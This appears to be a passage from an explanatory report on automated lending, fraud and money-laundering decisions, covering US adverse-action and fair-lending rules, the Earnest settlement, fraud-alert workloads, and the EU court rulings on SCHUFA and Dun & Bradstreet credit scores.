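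The duty to give reasons also applies to some changes on existing accounts, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) notes. Cutting one customer's credit limit can count as adverse action, but usually does not if the lender does it because she is behind on that account. Under the same exception, a borrower in arrears may get no statement of reasons under Regulation B when the lender refuses hardship help, although mortgage servicers have separate duties to explain. Someone who accepts a loan at a higher price than she hoped for does not get a statement under Regulation B either.

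### How a lender gets reasons out of a model

Lenders use reason codes, which are short standard phrases linked to the factors in a model. The CFPB accepts two methods for choosing them, along with any other that gives substantially similar results. The two methods compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, either among people who scored at or slightly above the cut-off or among all applicants. The factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average become the reasons.

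Suppose a simple scorecard has four factors and a cut-off of 200 points, and an applicant scores 160.

| Factor | Applicant | Average just above cut-off | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 70 | 72 | 2 | 98 | 28 |
| Card balances relative to limits | 30 | 55 | 25 | 60 | 30 |
| Age of oldest account | 25 | 35 | 10 | 48 | 23 |
| Recent credit applications | 35 | 42 | 7 | 44 | 9 |
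| Total | 160 | 204 | 44 | 250 | 90 |

Both methods rank card balances first, but one ranks payment history last and the other ranks it second. If the lender gives only two reasons, the second reason will be the age of the applicant's accounts under the first method and her payment history under the other. The comparison with people just above the cut-off is more useful to her because it shows how she differed from applicants who narrowly passed.

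A scorecard adds up separate points for each factor, but in a complex model the effect of one factor can depend on another. Suppose the model gives a typical approved applicant a 4% chance of default. High card balances alone would raise this to 6%, and a short time in the current job alone would raise it to 5%, but the two together raise it to 13%. There is no single correct way to divide this nine-point increase between them. If card balances are added first, they account for two points and the job for seven; if the job is added first, it accounts for one point and card balances for eight. A common method, Shapley values, averages over the possible orders and gives card balances five points and the job four. If the lender instead compares the applicant with people who are also new to their jobs, card balances account for all of the remaining difference.

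When a model uses many variables, the lender has to group related ones before ranking them by how much they lower an applicant's score. For example, twelve variables might all measure how low her bank balance runs, each lowering her score by 2 points, while recent credit applications lower it by 5. A program that ranks the variables one by one will put recent applications first, although low balances lower her score by 24 points in total.

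A lender can test whether its decline letters give the right reasons by taking a few hundred declined applications, replacing the stated factor in each with a value typical of approved applicants, and scoring them again. If changing a factor the letter left out often moves the score more, the method for selecting reasons is choosing the wrong ones. The tester should also change factors in pairs, because when either of two problems is enough to get an application declined, fixing only one will barely change the score.

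### What CFPB examiners found in January 2025

The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes examinations of lenders' credit scoring models, some of which had more than a thousand variables. Some car lenders, which the report does not name, had never checked whether the reasons they gave for their lending decisions were accurate. Examiners told the lenders to test and validate how they chose the principal reasons.

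They also found that these lenders had no adequate process for checking whether a variable might stand in for race or another protected characteristic before putting it into a model. The lenders kept any variable that seemed to improve accuracy, without having to establish by how much.

Examiners of credit card lenders found worse approval and pricing outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white applicants. They then used open-source tools to build alternative versions of the lenders' models, keeping the same type of algorithm and credit strategy. Most of the models they reviewed had an alternative that appeared to reduce the gap meaningfully while predicting about as well. The examiners directed the lenders to search for such alternatives and document their choices.

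Those directions relied largely on disparate impact, under which a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group and the lender either can't justify it or could meet the same need with less harm. A model that never uses race can still have a disparate impact. Disparate treatment is a separate concept that means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic.

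### What changed on disparate impact

The CFPB has since stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement, according to its *Fair Lending Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau 2024*, released in December 2025. The agency closed the parts of open examinations and investigations that relied on disparate impact, and now concentrates on "direct evidence of intentional racial discrimination and identified victims".

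In April 2026 the agency also changed Regulation B, which had recognised an "effects test", another name for disparate impact, since 1977. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) replaces that language with a statement that the Act does not provide for the test. A neutral factor is now unlawful under the regulation only if it is a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it intending to favour or harm people on that basis. Outside special credit programmes, age is the only protected characteristic that a credit score may use as a variable, and it may not count against an elderly applicant.

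The CFPB's revised ECOA rule has applied since 21 July 2026. Fair-lending groups and two analytics firms sued over it in Washington in May but did not ask the court to suspend it, and written arguments continue until 12 January 2027 (Mondaq, *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group filed a second case in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

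If the plaintiffs win, lenders may avoid liability for what they did in the meantime. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects a creditor that follows an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* argues that a revived effects test should therefore apply only to conduct after the ruling. What courts would accept as good faith is less certain.

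The change matters most for cards, car loans and personal loans. *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026) notes that disparate impact claims over mortgages remain possible under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court recognised them in 2015. Several states also allow such claims. Illinois will extend them to lending from 1 January 2027, and *September 2026 Regulatory Update* (Ncontracts, 2026) says the state's law will cover credit scoring, pricing models and automated underwriting.

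The January 2025 findings are not on the CFPB's list, *Withdrawn Guidance*, but they came from a report on examinations and bound only the lenders examined. The instruction to look for less discriminatory models no longer has a basis in Regulation B, though the finding about inaccurate reasons still does. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew two circulars on adverse action notices, one of them about complex algorithms, and an opinion on unfavourable changes to existing credit. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) notes that these withdrawals did not change the statutes, regulations or official interpretations. A lender still can't excuse a vague or false reason by saying that its model is too complicated.

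A lender with only card customers in a state without its own rule might now decide to stop looking for fairer models. That would be shortsighted if the examiners were right that many alternatives are almost as accurate, because the lender could approve more people who are creditworthy at almost no cost. It needs legal advice on how to run the search, since someone could claim that rebuilding a model specifically to change approval rates by race is intentional discrimination.

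### Overrides above and below the cut-off

The legal risk from human discretion in lending has fallen less than the risk from models. The CFPB's revised commentary says that scoring systems generally avoid disparate treatment, but that it could occur where a lender combines a score with individual discretion. Cooley's *Key Fair Lending Updates From the Fed's 2025 Interagency Webinar* reports that the Federal Reserve also stressed robust monitoring of discretionary lending in December 2025.

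An underwriter can approve an applicant who scores below the cut-off (a low-side override) or decline one who scores above it (a high-side override). Either decision can be sound, because an applicant with 570 points may have savings that were not in the model's data, and one with 610 may have submitted a forged payslip.

A test of the model does not detect bias in underwriters' overrides. If underwriters tend to give the benefit of the doubt to applicants who remind them of themselves, lending may be unequal even when the scores are even-handed. The lender can look for this by comparing override rates between groups with similar scores.

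| Score | Override | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560–579 | Approved despite the score | 48 of 400 (12%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| 580–599 | Declined despite the score | 15 of 500 (3%) | 20 of 250 (8%) |

Each gap would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If underwriters had treated group B as they treated group A, about 14 more group B members below the cut-off would have received a loan, and about 12 fewer above it would have been denied one.

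The figures do not prove discrimination, because more people in group A may have sent in proof of savings. To check, the lender should compare only applicants who sent it, and find out whether underwriters phoned people in group A to ask for it but did not ask group B. Comparing pairs of files with similar scores and different outcomes is a good way to see this. The lender should test price changes the same way, because an underwriter can accept everyone and still give discounts mainly to one group.

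Lenders generally may not ask credit card or personal loan applicants about their race, so many estimate it from surname and address. Wrong estimates put some applicants in the wrong group, which usually makes a real gap between groups look smaller, so a small measured gap may understate the real one. The CFPB would probably not act on such statistics alone, because it focuses on direct evidence, but a state, another federal agency or a private plaintiff might.

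### The Earnest settlement

This testing doesn't work if underwriters don't record their overrides. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* alleges, among other things, that underwriters at the student lender Earnest Operations did not record theirs. Earnest denied the allegations but agreed in July 2025 to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million in a settlement that was not an admission.

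Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception to its model. According to the attorney general, underwriters in practice could override approvals, refusals and prices until 2018, without a written policy on how to make exceptions or an established way to record them. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no guidance on how to weigh them. An applicant with a job at a top law firm could get a discount that the score didn't support. Some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes, and staff discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages.

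The office also alleged that Earnest designed a later model, at least in part, to replicate those earlier decisions. This is the most worrying allegation, because a model trained on inconsistent human judgement will apply that judgement to every applicant while appearing objective.

The attorney general also alleged that, until September 2017, one of Earnest's models used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Until June 2023, a fixed rule allegedly rejected anyone who was neither a citizen nor a green card holder, without assessing whether they could repay. The attorney general said Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact.

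Earnest's refusal letters gave wrong reasons when the drop-down menu that employees had to choose from left out factors the models used, such as the college default rate. The company later used a model to generate the reasons. When it failed to produce one, the case went to an employee who could not see why the underwriting model had declined the application.

Under the settlement, Earnest must document every underwriting decision, whether made by a model or a person, and keep the records for four years. It must test its models for fairness every year and after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must also control overrides, use interpretable models, and be able to check the accuracy of each reason it gives in a letter. It may no longer use a college's rank or default rate.

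The 2026 change to Regulation B would make the federal claim about college default rates much harder to bring today. It would not affect the claim about false reasons, and Massachusetts also relied on its own consumer protection law.

### Automatic approvals and reviewed refusals

Many lenders approve clear cases automatically and have their underwriters review only refusals. There is a good case for this, since approved applicants get what they asked for, while a refusal may be due to an error that nobody else will find. If a lender receives 2,000 applications a day and the software would approve 1,200, reviewing only the other 800 cuts the number of reviews by 60%. This approach also fits the right to human review in the EU and Colorado, which refused applicants are the most likely to use.

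A wrong approval can harm the borrower as well as the lender. If the software overstates an applicant's income, she may get a loan she can't repay, which can damage her credit record and lead to debt collection.

The lender's own interest doesn't always protect the borrower. If a lender makes $400 on each small loan that is repaid and loses $700 on each default, it profits on average as long as fewer than 36% of borrowers default. It would therefore clearly approve an applicant with a 25% chance of default, although one in four such borrowers will get into trouble. US law requires card issuers and mortgage lenders to consider whether the customer can repay, but no general federal rule requires this for every personal loan.

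Reviewing only refusals also means that underwriters can add loans but never remove any. If they overturn 10% of the 800 daily refusals, the lender makes 80 more loans a day. If those borrowers default at the 12% rate the model predicted, about ten of the 80 will default.

A better definition of a clear approval would include whether the borrower can afford the loan. The software could approve an application on its own only if it has verified the borrower's income and the payments would leave enough to live on. It would send all other proposed approvals to an underwriter, along with the doubtful refusals. Approvals at a very high price also deserve review, because a better-informed lender might have offered a cheaper loan or none.

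When a borrower misses one of the first three payments, an underwriter should also reopen the file and look for a mistake the lender can learn from, because such borrowers often could not afford the loan from the start. If this happens with 1% of the 1,200 daily automatic approvals, underwriters will have 12 files a day to review, which will take about six hours at half an hour each.

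## Fraud review

A bank that lets a fraudulent transfer through may have only minutes to recover the money, while a lender that approves a bad loan still knows who owes it. Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, settles transfers within seconds, and the paying bank cannot reverse them. If the victim reports the fraud, the receiving bank freezes whatever is left in the account. Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026) report in *PixSim* that victims recovered about 9% of the value of accepted claims in 2025. In one case, criminals took money from five victims and moved R$863,000 through a chain of accounts in under five hours. The first accounts passed the money on within two to four minutes.

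Fraud is also much rarer than default, and the people behind it adapt. Most borrowers aren't trying to defeat the credit model, but a criminal with stolen card numbers can send small test payments, see which ones go through and change tactics the same day. The OCC warned in May 2026 that AI can help people commit fraud and lowers the barrier to entry for attackers, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). Last year's error rate therefore predicts this year's less reliably than it would in lending.

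### The arithmetic of false alerts

Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments a week, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are fraudulent. Its model catches 80% of the fraudulent payments and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest ones. Because honest payments outnumber fraudulent ones by 999 to 1, even this low error rate produces 4,995 false alerts a week, compared with 800 true ones, so only about 14% of alerts are correct.

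If *q* is the share of payments that are fraudulent, *r* the share of fraud the model catches and *f* the share of honest payments it flags, then

share of alerts that are right = *qr* ÷ (*qr* + (1 − *q*)*f*).

Because the fraud rate *q* is so small, reducing the false-flag rate *f* increases the share of correct alerts much more than raising the detection rate *r*. If a model caught every fraud but still flagged 0.5% of honest payments, 17% of its alerts would be correct. Halving *f* without changing *r* would bring that share to 24%.

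At six minutes each, the 5,795 alerts take about 580 hours to review, or 77 shifts of seven and a half hours. The bank can change the workload by moving the cut-off. The table shows three cut-offs, with plausible assumed catch rates of 60%, 80% and 90% and assumed false-flag rates of 0.1%, 0.5% and 1.5% of honest payments.

| Payments flagged | Frauds missed | Honest payments stopped | Alerts that are right | Review time |
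|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 800 or more | 400 | 999 | 38% | 160 hours |
| Score of 700 or more | 200 | 4,995 | 14% | 580 hours |
| Score of 600 or more | 100 | 14,985 | 6% | 1,590 hours |

Lowering the cut-off from 800 to 700 stops another 200 frauds and adds 420 hours of work. At $45 an hour, that pays for itself if the average fraud exceeds about $95. Lowering it to 600 stops only 100 more frauds and adds over 1,000 hours, so the average fraud would have to exceed about $450. Only 1% of the alerts added by this last step are right, so it would also stop 100 honest payments for every extra fraud. A bank that looks only at the table's 6% will underestimate how poor this step is.

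Banks can avoid much of this work by texting customers to confirm flagged payments. If 70% of the honest customers in the middle row confirm, about 2,300 alerts remain, which take 230 hours to review. This works well against stolen cards but badly against scams in which a criminal has talked the customer into paying, because the victim will confirm the payment too.

### What software can do alone

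The OCC doesn't prescribe which fraud decisions need a person. The table gives one defensible division, from the mildest action to the most serious.

| Action | Can software act alone? | What the bank should add |
|---|---|---|
| Extra authentication | Yes | Another route for customers who cannot pass the check |
| Hold on one payment | Yes | A time limit, and enough staff to work the queue |
| Release of a hold | Only if the customer confirms through a safe channel, or within tight caps | An investigator's approval in all other cases |
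| Account closure | No | A person who reads the whole file and, where the law allows, hears the customer |
| Report to the authorities | No | An investigator who decides whether the suspicion is real |

**Extra authentication** asks the customer to prove who they are, for example with a one-time code. It takes an honest customer a few seconds, unless they are abroad without their usual phone. AI assistants that log in with a customer's own password have made these checks harder to design. The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* explains that a bank's systems can't distinguish these agents from the customer. JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Charles Schwab refused them access in October 2026, while Wells Fargo's new terms treat any payment an agent starts as authorised by the customer. Those terms may not settle a dispute, since Crowell & Moring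 note that giving an agent access does not by itself determine whether a transfer was authorised under federal payment rules. A code sent to an inbox the agent can read proves little, so for large payments the bank should ask for something only the person can provide.

A hold has to be automatic because no investigator can respond in seconds, but the bank also has to decide what happens if nobody reviews it in time. In Brazil, a bank may hold a suspicious Pix transfer for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, after which the payment goes through unless the bank has refused it. Zeimarani and colleagues simulated this system using a model calibrated to central bank data, in which each review takes six minutes. Under one fixed rule for raising alerts, 52% of alerts expired before an analyst reviewed them. Matching analysts' shifts to the times when alerts arrived cut that to 2% without adding staff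 hours.

A hold that expires in this way is an automatic release, even though nobody designed it as one. The bank should count expired holds with its other automatic releases and watch the number closely. Refusing every payment whose hold expires would protect the money, but it would also block honest customers' payments because the bank was short of staff.

**Releasing a hold** is in the OCC's top tier because the system acts directly and the bank may be unable to reverse the result. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists systems that release fraud holds among the uses that examiners may review more closely. Another reason for closer review is that about one in seven held payments is fraudulent, compared with one in 1,000 payments overall, as calculated above. An agent that releases holds handles only these riskier payments,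 and criminals have a strong incentive to learn what makes it release one.

Automatically releasing a held payment is less worrying when the customer has confirmed it by text, because the account holder has made the decision. But if a thief has changed the phone number on the account, the text will go to the thief. The software should pass the case to an investigator when contact details have changed recently or the payment looks like a known type of scam.

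Closing an account can cut someone off from their salary and make their regular bills bounce. It is seldom urgent, because a hold protects the money while somebody investigates. According to Mondaq's *OCC Issues Bulletins On Customer Financial Record Protections And Politicized Debanking*, the OCC, a US bank regulator, said in September 2025 that discriminatory account restrictions could count against a bank in licensing decisions and in ratings of its community lending.

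### Dividing alerts between a model and a small team

The bank in the example needs 580 hours of review a week. Ten investigators provide about 375, so someone has to choose which alerts they review. The simplest method sends them the cases where the model's prediction is least certain. This method ignores whether an investigator would do any better than the model on those cases, which researchers in a field called learning to defer try to estimate.

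Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, divide the problem into three parts. One model estimates how likely a case is to be fraud. A second model uses past decisions to estimate how likely each analyst is to judge that case correctly. This second model needs only one analyst's decision on each past case, which is all most banks have. A solver then assigns a batch of cases at once to minimize the expected cost of errors without giving anyone more cases than they can handle.

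Assigning the batch as a whole matters because the best analyst can't take every case. Suppose Ana is right on 95% of easy cases and 90% of hard ones, while Ben is right on 94% and 60%. If there is one easy case and one hard case, and each analyst can take only one, Ana should get the hard one. That gives 1.84 correct decisions on average, compared with 1.55 the other way round. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) makes the same point about fraud teams.

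Alves and colleagues tested their method on synthetic bank account applications modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. A first model flagged suspicious applications, and the method divided these alerts between a classifier and nine analysts. Depending on the scenario, a missed fraud cost about 3.5 to 88 times as much as a wrongly rejected application. The method cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with the alternatives.

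The analysts were synthetic too. The researchers generated the analysts' mistakes with a formula that made errors depend on the features of each case, which is more realistic than random errors but leaves out fatigue, boredom and staff turnover. *FiFAR* (2023), a public dataset for the same kind of research, has 50 simulated analysts and 300 test scenarios. Most of the 2024 study's researchers work for Feedzai, which sells fraud detection software. The 8.4% figure is a reason for a bank to run a trial with its own staff.

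The best routing rule also depends on how many people are working. In the Pix simulation, a rule with fixed cut-offs did better than one that accounted for the queue when the team was at full strength, but it lost that advantage when the team was halved. A bank that tests its routing at full staffing should also test it at reduced staffing, such as during holidays.

Investigators' accuracy is hard to measure. The bank soon learns whether a released payment was fraudulent, because the victim complains. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* points out that the bank may never learn this about a declined payment. An investigator who declines nearly everything will therefore appear to make almost no errors. The bank can correct for this by contacting a random sample of customers whose payments were declined and finding out how many were honest.

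### Explanations for fraud analysts

Two experiments with the same three professional analysts tested whether explanations of a model's score help. They reviewed payments to a large online retailer whose model automatically approved 82.1% of transactions and declined 3.2%. The experiments covered payments with scores between the approval and decline cut-offs.

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which analysts reviewed a sample of payments, half of them fraudulent. The analysts were right 62% of the time when they saw only the transaction data, but 51% when they also saw the model's score. Adding an explanation, which listed the six factors that most affected the score, raised accuracy to between 57% and 60%. The improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant, though it seemed to offer modest support for explanations.

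Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions. They used the actual fraud rate for these payments, 15%, and let analysts escalate doubtful cases to a senior colleague. They measured lost revenue instead of accuracy, which is a poor measure here because approving every payment would be correct 85% of the time. Analysts saw 500 transactions under each condition. In one condition, the explanation listed random factors.

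| What analysts saw | Average time per case | Revenue lost through errors | Cases escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 79 seconds | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 51 seconds | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Data, score and a real explanation (three methods) | 58 to 67 seconds | 9.7% to 11.6% | 2.6% to 3.2% |
| Data, score and a random explanation | 56 seconds | 9.0% | 1.2% |

The score made analysts faster without a significant change in lost revenue. Much of the time saved came from fewer escalations, which the researchers counted as ten extra minutes each. Real explanations slowed analysts down again and gave no measurable benefit over random ones, but analysts reported being sure of their decision more often with an explanation (up to 36% of cases) than with the score alone (24%).

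Only three analysts took part, and they saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may account for some of the differences. The result still contrasts with the microloan research, in which explanations helped evaluators who had a detailed file. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the fraud model used the same signals as the analysts, so they learned nothing new from its explanations. An analyst with about a minute per case also has little time to check an explanation against the evidence.

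The analysts identified only about half of the fraudulent payments when they had the data and the score. These were the hard cases in the middle of the range, so the rate may be better elsewhere. But if the bank's investigators did no better on its 800 true alerts, they would release 400 frauds, and the whole system would stop 40% of fraud instead of 80%. Banks should report the combined figure to their boards, because the model's catch rate includes frauds that investigators later release.

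### Closing money-laundering alerts

Banks also monitor payments for signs of money laundering, such as many cash deposits just below a reporting limit. An analyst reviews each alert and either closes it or escalates it to an investigator, who decides whether the bank must send the authorities a suspicious activity report. In the United States, a bank generally has 30 days to file after detecting the relevant facts, and it may not tell the customer about the report. Because the bank has weeks rather than seconds, speed is a weak reason to leave people out of these decisions.

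Automatic closure is attractive because most alerts are false. Suppose a bank gets 10,000 alerts a month and should report 300 of them. An AI agent closes 8,500 alerts, and 99% of those closures are correct. The other 1% are 85 cases that the bank should have reported, or 28% of the 300. An auditor who checks 200 closed alerts has a 13% chance of finding no errors. Customer complaints are also unlikely to reveal these errors, since a money launderer has little reason to object when the bank closes an alert.

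Research on cybersecurity, where AI agents also close alerts, shows one way such errors arise. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) compared several agents on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them real attacks, and found that agents tended to dismiss an attack when their searches returned no records. The researchers' redesigned agent missed four of the ten attacks where it hit an empty search, but only three of the other 215. A bank's agent could make the same mistake if it searched for a company under a misspelt name, found nothing and took that as a sign that there was no fraud. The bank can forbid the agent to close an alert because a search came back empty, and require it to try again or escalate.

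If the bank trains its next model on past alerts and labels every closed one "not suspicious", the model will learn to ignore whatever the agent missed. The bank can get more accurate labels and measure the agent's errors by having investigators work through a random sample of alerts without seeing the agent's conclusions.

The bank is responsible for each report it files and each decision not to file one. US banks must appoint an officer responsible for compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. Errors in handling alerts can breach the Act whether a person or an agent made them. In April 2026 the OCC withdrew a 2021 statement on models used for money-laundering compliance, so banks must now use the general model guidance, which excludes agents.

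A cautious bank might respond by reporting every alert with a high score, but this gives investigators too many useless reports and exposes innocent customers to official attention. According to Mondaq, the OCC reminded banks in September 2025 that voluntary reports must rest on concrete suspicious activity, a standard that a score alone hardly meets. An agent can collect the transactions and draft the report, but an investigator should be able to explain what the customer did that was suspicious without referring to the score.

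### Bank of America's frozen benefit cards

During the pandemic, Bank of America issued the prepaid cards on which California and several other states paid unemployment benefits. Criminals targeted the programme, and some made false claims that money had been stolen from their cards. In the autumn of 2020 the bank replaced proper investigation of theft claims with an automated filter, which the CFPB described as a simple set of flags that could trigger an account freeze. A cardholder who reported a real theft could therefore lose both the stolen money and access to the rest of her benefits.

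Cardholders complained and sued, and in June 2021 a federal court in California restricted the bank's use of the filter. In July 2022 the CFPB fined the bank $100 million, the OCC fined it $125 million, and the regulators ordered it to compensate the people harmed. These orders came well over a year after the first freezes, a long wait for people living on unemployment benefits.

The bank could have found the problem much earlier by investigating 300 randomly chosen frozen accounts each week to see how many belonged to honest people.

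### Whether speed justifies lighter rules

The EU's AI Act leaves fraud detection out of its high-risk credit category, and Colorado's law excludes it too. The argument for treating fraud tools leniently is that if a bank needed a person's approval before each hold, most of the money would be gone before anyone looked. Detailed disclosure could also teach criminals how to avoid detection.

The need for speed is a convincing reason to automate only the first few seconds, until a hold is in place. After that, the money is safe and the customer is the one who needs a quick decision. That is a reason to have more investigators and a staffed phone line, but it doesn't justify automatic account closures or freezes that last for weeks. The need for secrecy is also limited, because a bank can tell a customer how to get a mistaken hold lifted without revealing what triggered it.

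Banks' incentives make lighter rules riskier. A bank that must refund stolen payments bears that loss, while most of the harm from a false hold falls on the customer, so the bank will tend to stop too many payments. US banks often owe no refund when a customer is tricked into authorising a payment, which gives them an incentive to stop too few. In a Bloomberg interview republished by The Business Times, Ruta Merkeviciute of the European Banking Authority said that false positives are one of the concerns about automated fraud detection, even though the authority's staff accept a high degree of automation there.

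A sensible rule would let software place a narrow hold without approval, then require the bank to meet a deadline for human review and to track how long honest customers wait. In the example with 4,995 false alerts, an average wait of ten minutes adds up to about 830 hours of customers' time a week. An average wait of two days adds up to nearly 240,000 hours, even though the model and its error rate are the same.

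## Risk scores that others act on

When a lender refuses someone because of a score it bought, the lender and the credit bureau can each refer the customer to the other. The lender cites the score, and the bureau replies that it only supplies a probability and that lenders decide for themselves. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, a German commentary on these disputes, compares this to a game of ping-pong.

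The same thing can happen inside one bank. If the compliance department rates a customer as high-risk and the branch always turns such customers away, the employee who signs the rejection letter is only announcing the result of the rating. A score is the real decision when it determines the outcome almost regardless of what else anyone knows about the person.

### SCHUFA: when producing a score is a decision

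SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit bureau, says it holds data on about 68 million people, according to the consumer federation vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026). PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* describes the case of a woman who applied to TeamBank for a €5,000 loan in July 2018. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%, which TeamBank classed as "significantly increased to high risk". The bank refused her the loan, although SCHUFA had no record of missed payments.

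The applicant asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to intervene, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

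In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU held that a credit bureau makes an automated decision under Article 22 by producing a score if the firm that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation, and all sides accepted that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. To establish a significant effect on the applicant, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

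The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If scoring only counted as preparation for a decision, the bureau would not have to explain its logic to the applicant. The bank might have to explain the score but couldn't, because banks generally don't know how the bureau arrived at it.

A bureau whose scores are decisive therefore needs one of Article 22's exceptions. The Wiesbaden court found only one German provision that might provide one, and doubted that the provision complied with EU law. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

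The ruling does not make every score a decision, because its result rests on a factual finding about how third parties use the score (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The same score can fall under Article 22 for one lender and outside it for another, so a bureau can't work out its legal position without knowing how its clients use the score.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what explanation the customer is owed

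In the second case, an Austrian phone operator refused a customer, named only as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The information Dun & Bradstreet later disclosed did not explain the refusal. The score it gave her suggested very good credit, and it said only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

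An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet owed a woman more information about how it had scored her, but the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. She challenged that refusal in a Vienna court, which appointed an expert. The expert said the company should disclose her data, the formula, the value she was assigned for each factor, and the ranges of data that are assigned the same value. The company would also have to list the scores it produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

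In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that a customer had a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because a customer could not readily understand either. She must be able to tell which of her data the company used, and the complexity of the company's system does not excuse it from explaining.

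The Court suggested that it may be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Such an explanation might read: "You scored 41 and needed 50. With three years at your current address instead of eight months, you would have scored 53." If she has lived there for six years, she has found the error and can prove it with a lease. She can also ask to see the data under a separate part of the same article, which helps when the error is in something the explanation leaves out.

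Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets excused it from disclosing more. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests case by case. The Court also found that EU law does not allow Austria's rule, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret.

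### Proving that the score mattered

The Wiesbaden court applied both judgments in November 2025. TeamBank had argued that the score was only one of many considerations, alongside income and existing debts. PPC Land reports that the court still found the bank's reliance sufficient, partly because SCHUFA had built a special scorecard for this loan product. SCHUFA had to explain why this applicant's data produced 85.96%, rank the factors by influence and describe how changes would alter the score.

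Other courts disagreed about how much a customer must prove. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, the regional court in Bamberg inferred in March 2025 that the score was clearly decisive, based on letters from banks and the fact that firms pay for it. Three months later the Nuremberg appeal court held, in *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), that it is not enough that the score might have influenced a decision. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), ruled similarly in June 2026. A mail-order company had looked up a man's score, but the lower court had not established whether the company then refused him anything.

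This standard is hard for customers to meet because they can't see a bank's internal files. Germany's Federal Court of Justice eased it in October 2026, in cases brought by four people who wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated their scores. The court sent the cases back to the appeal court in Dresden, which had not examined whether the scores had been decisive. But dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that if SCHUFA sends a firm a score and the firm turns the person down around the same time, courts will now presume that the score was decisive. A bureau will struggle to rebut that presumption without its clients' records, so bureaus now have a good reason to ask lenders how they use scores.

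A new German law removes much of the problem. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026) added section 37a to the Federal Data Protection Act, effective 20 November 2026. The section authorises automated decisions based on scores but bars firms from building the scores from sensitive data, age, sex, names, social media, bank account payments or addresses. The industry association Bitkom (2026) objected to the draft's absolute ban on address data. The previous provision had allowed such data as long as it was not the only input.

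Under section 37a, whoever produces a score must disclose on request the data used, the weight of the most influential criteria, what the score means and who received it. A person no longer needs to have been refused before asking (Reuters, *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht*, 2026). Anyone affected by a decision based on the score may also contest that decision and have a human decide.

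In September 2025, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), went further and barred the credit bureau KSV1870 from scoring a complainant for automated decisions without consent.

### Finding out whether a score is decisive

A lender can apply the SCHUFA test internally. It should check how often outcomes follow the score, whether staff have other information, and what happens when that information contradicts the score.

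Suppose two lenders, Alder and Birch, buy the same score. Each receives 10,000 applications, of which 2,000 score below 90. Alder's software declines everyone below 90. Birch's underwriters treat the score as one of several inputs.

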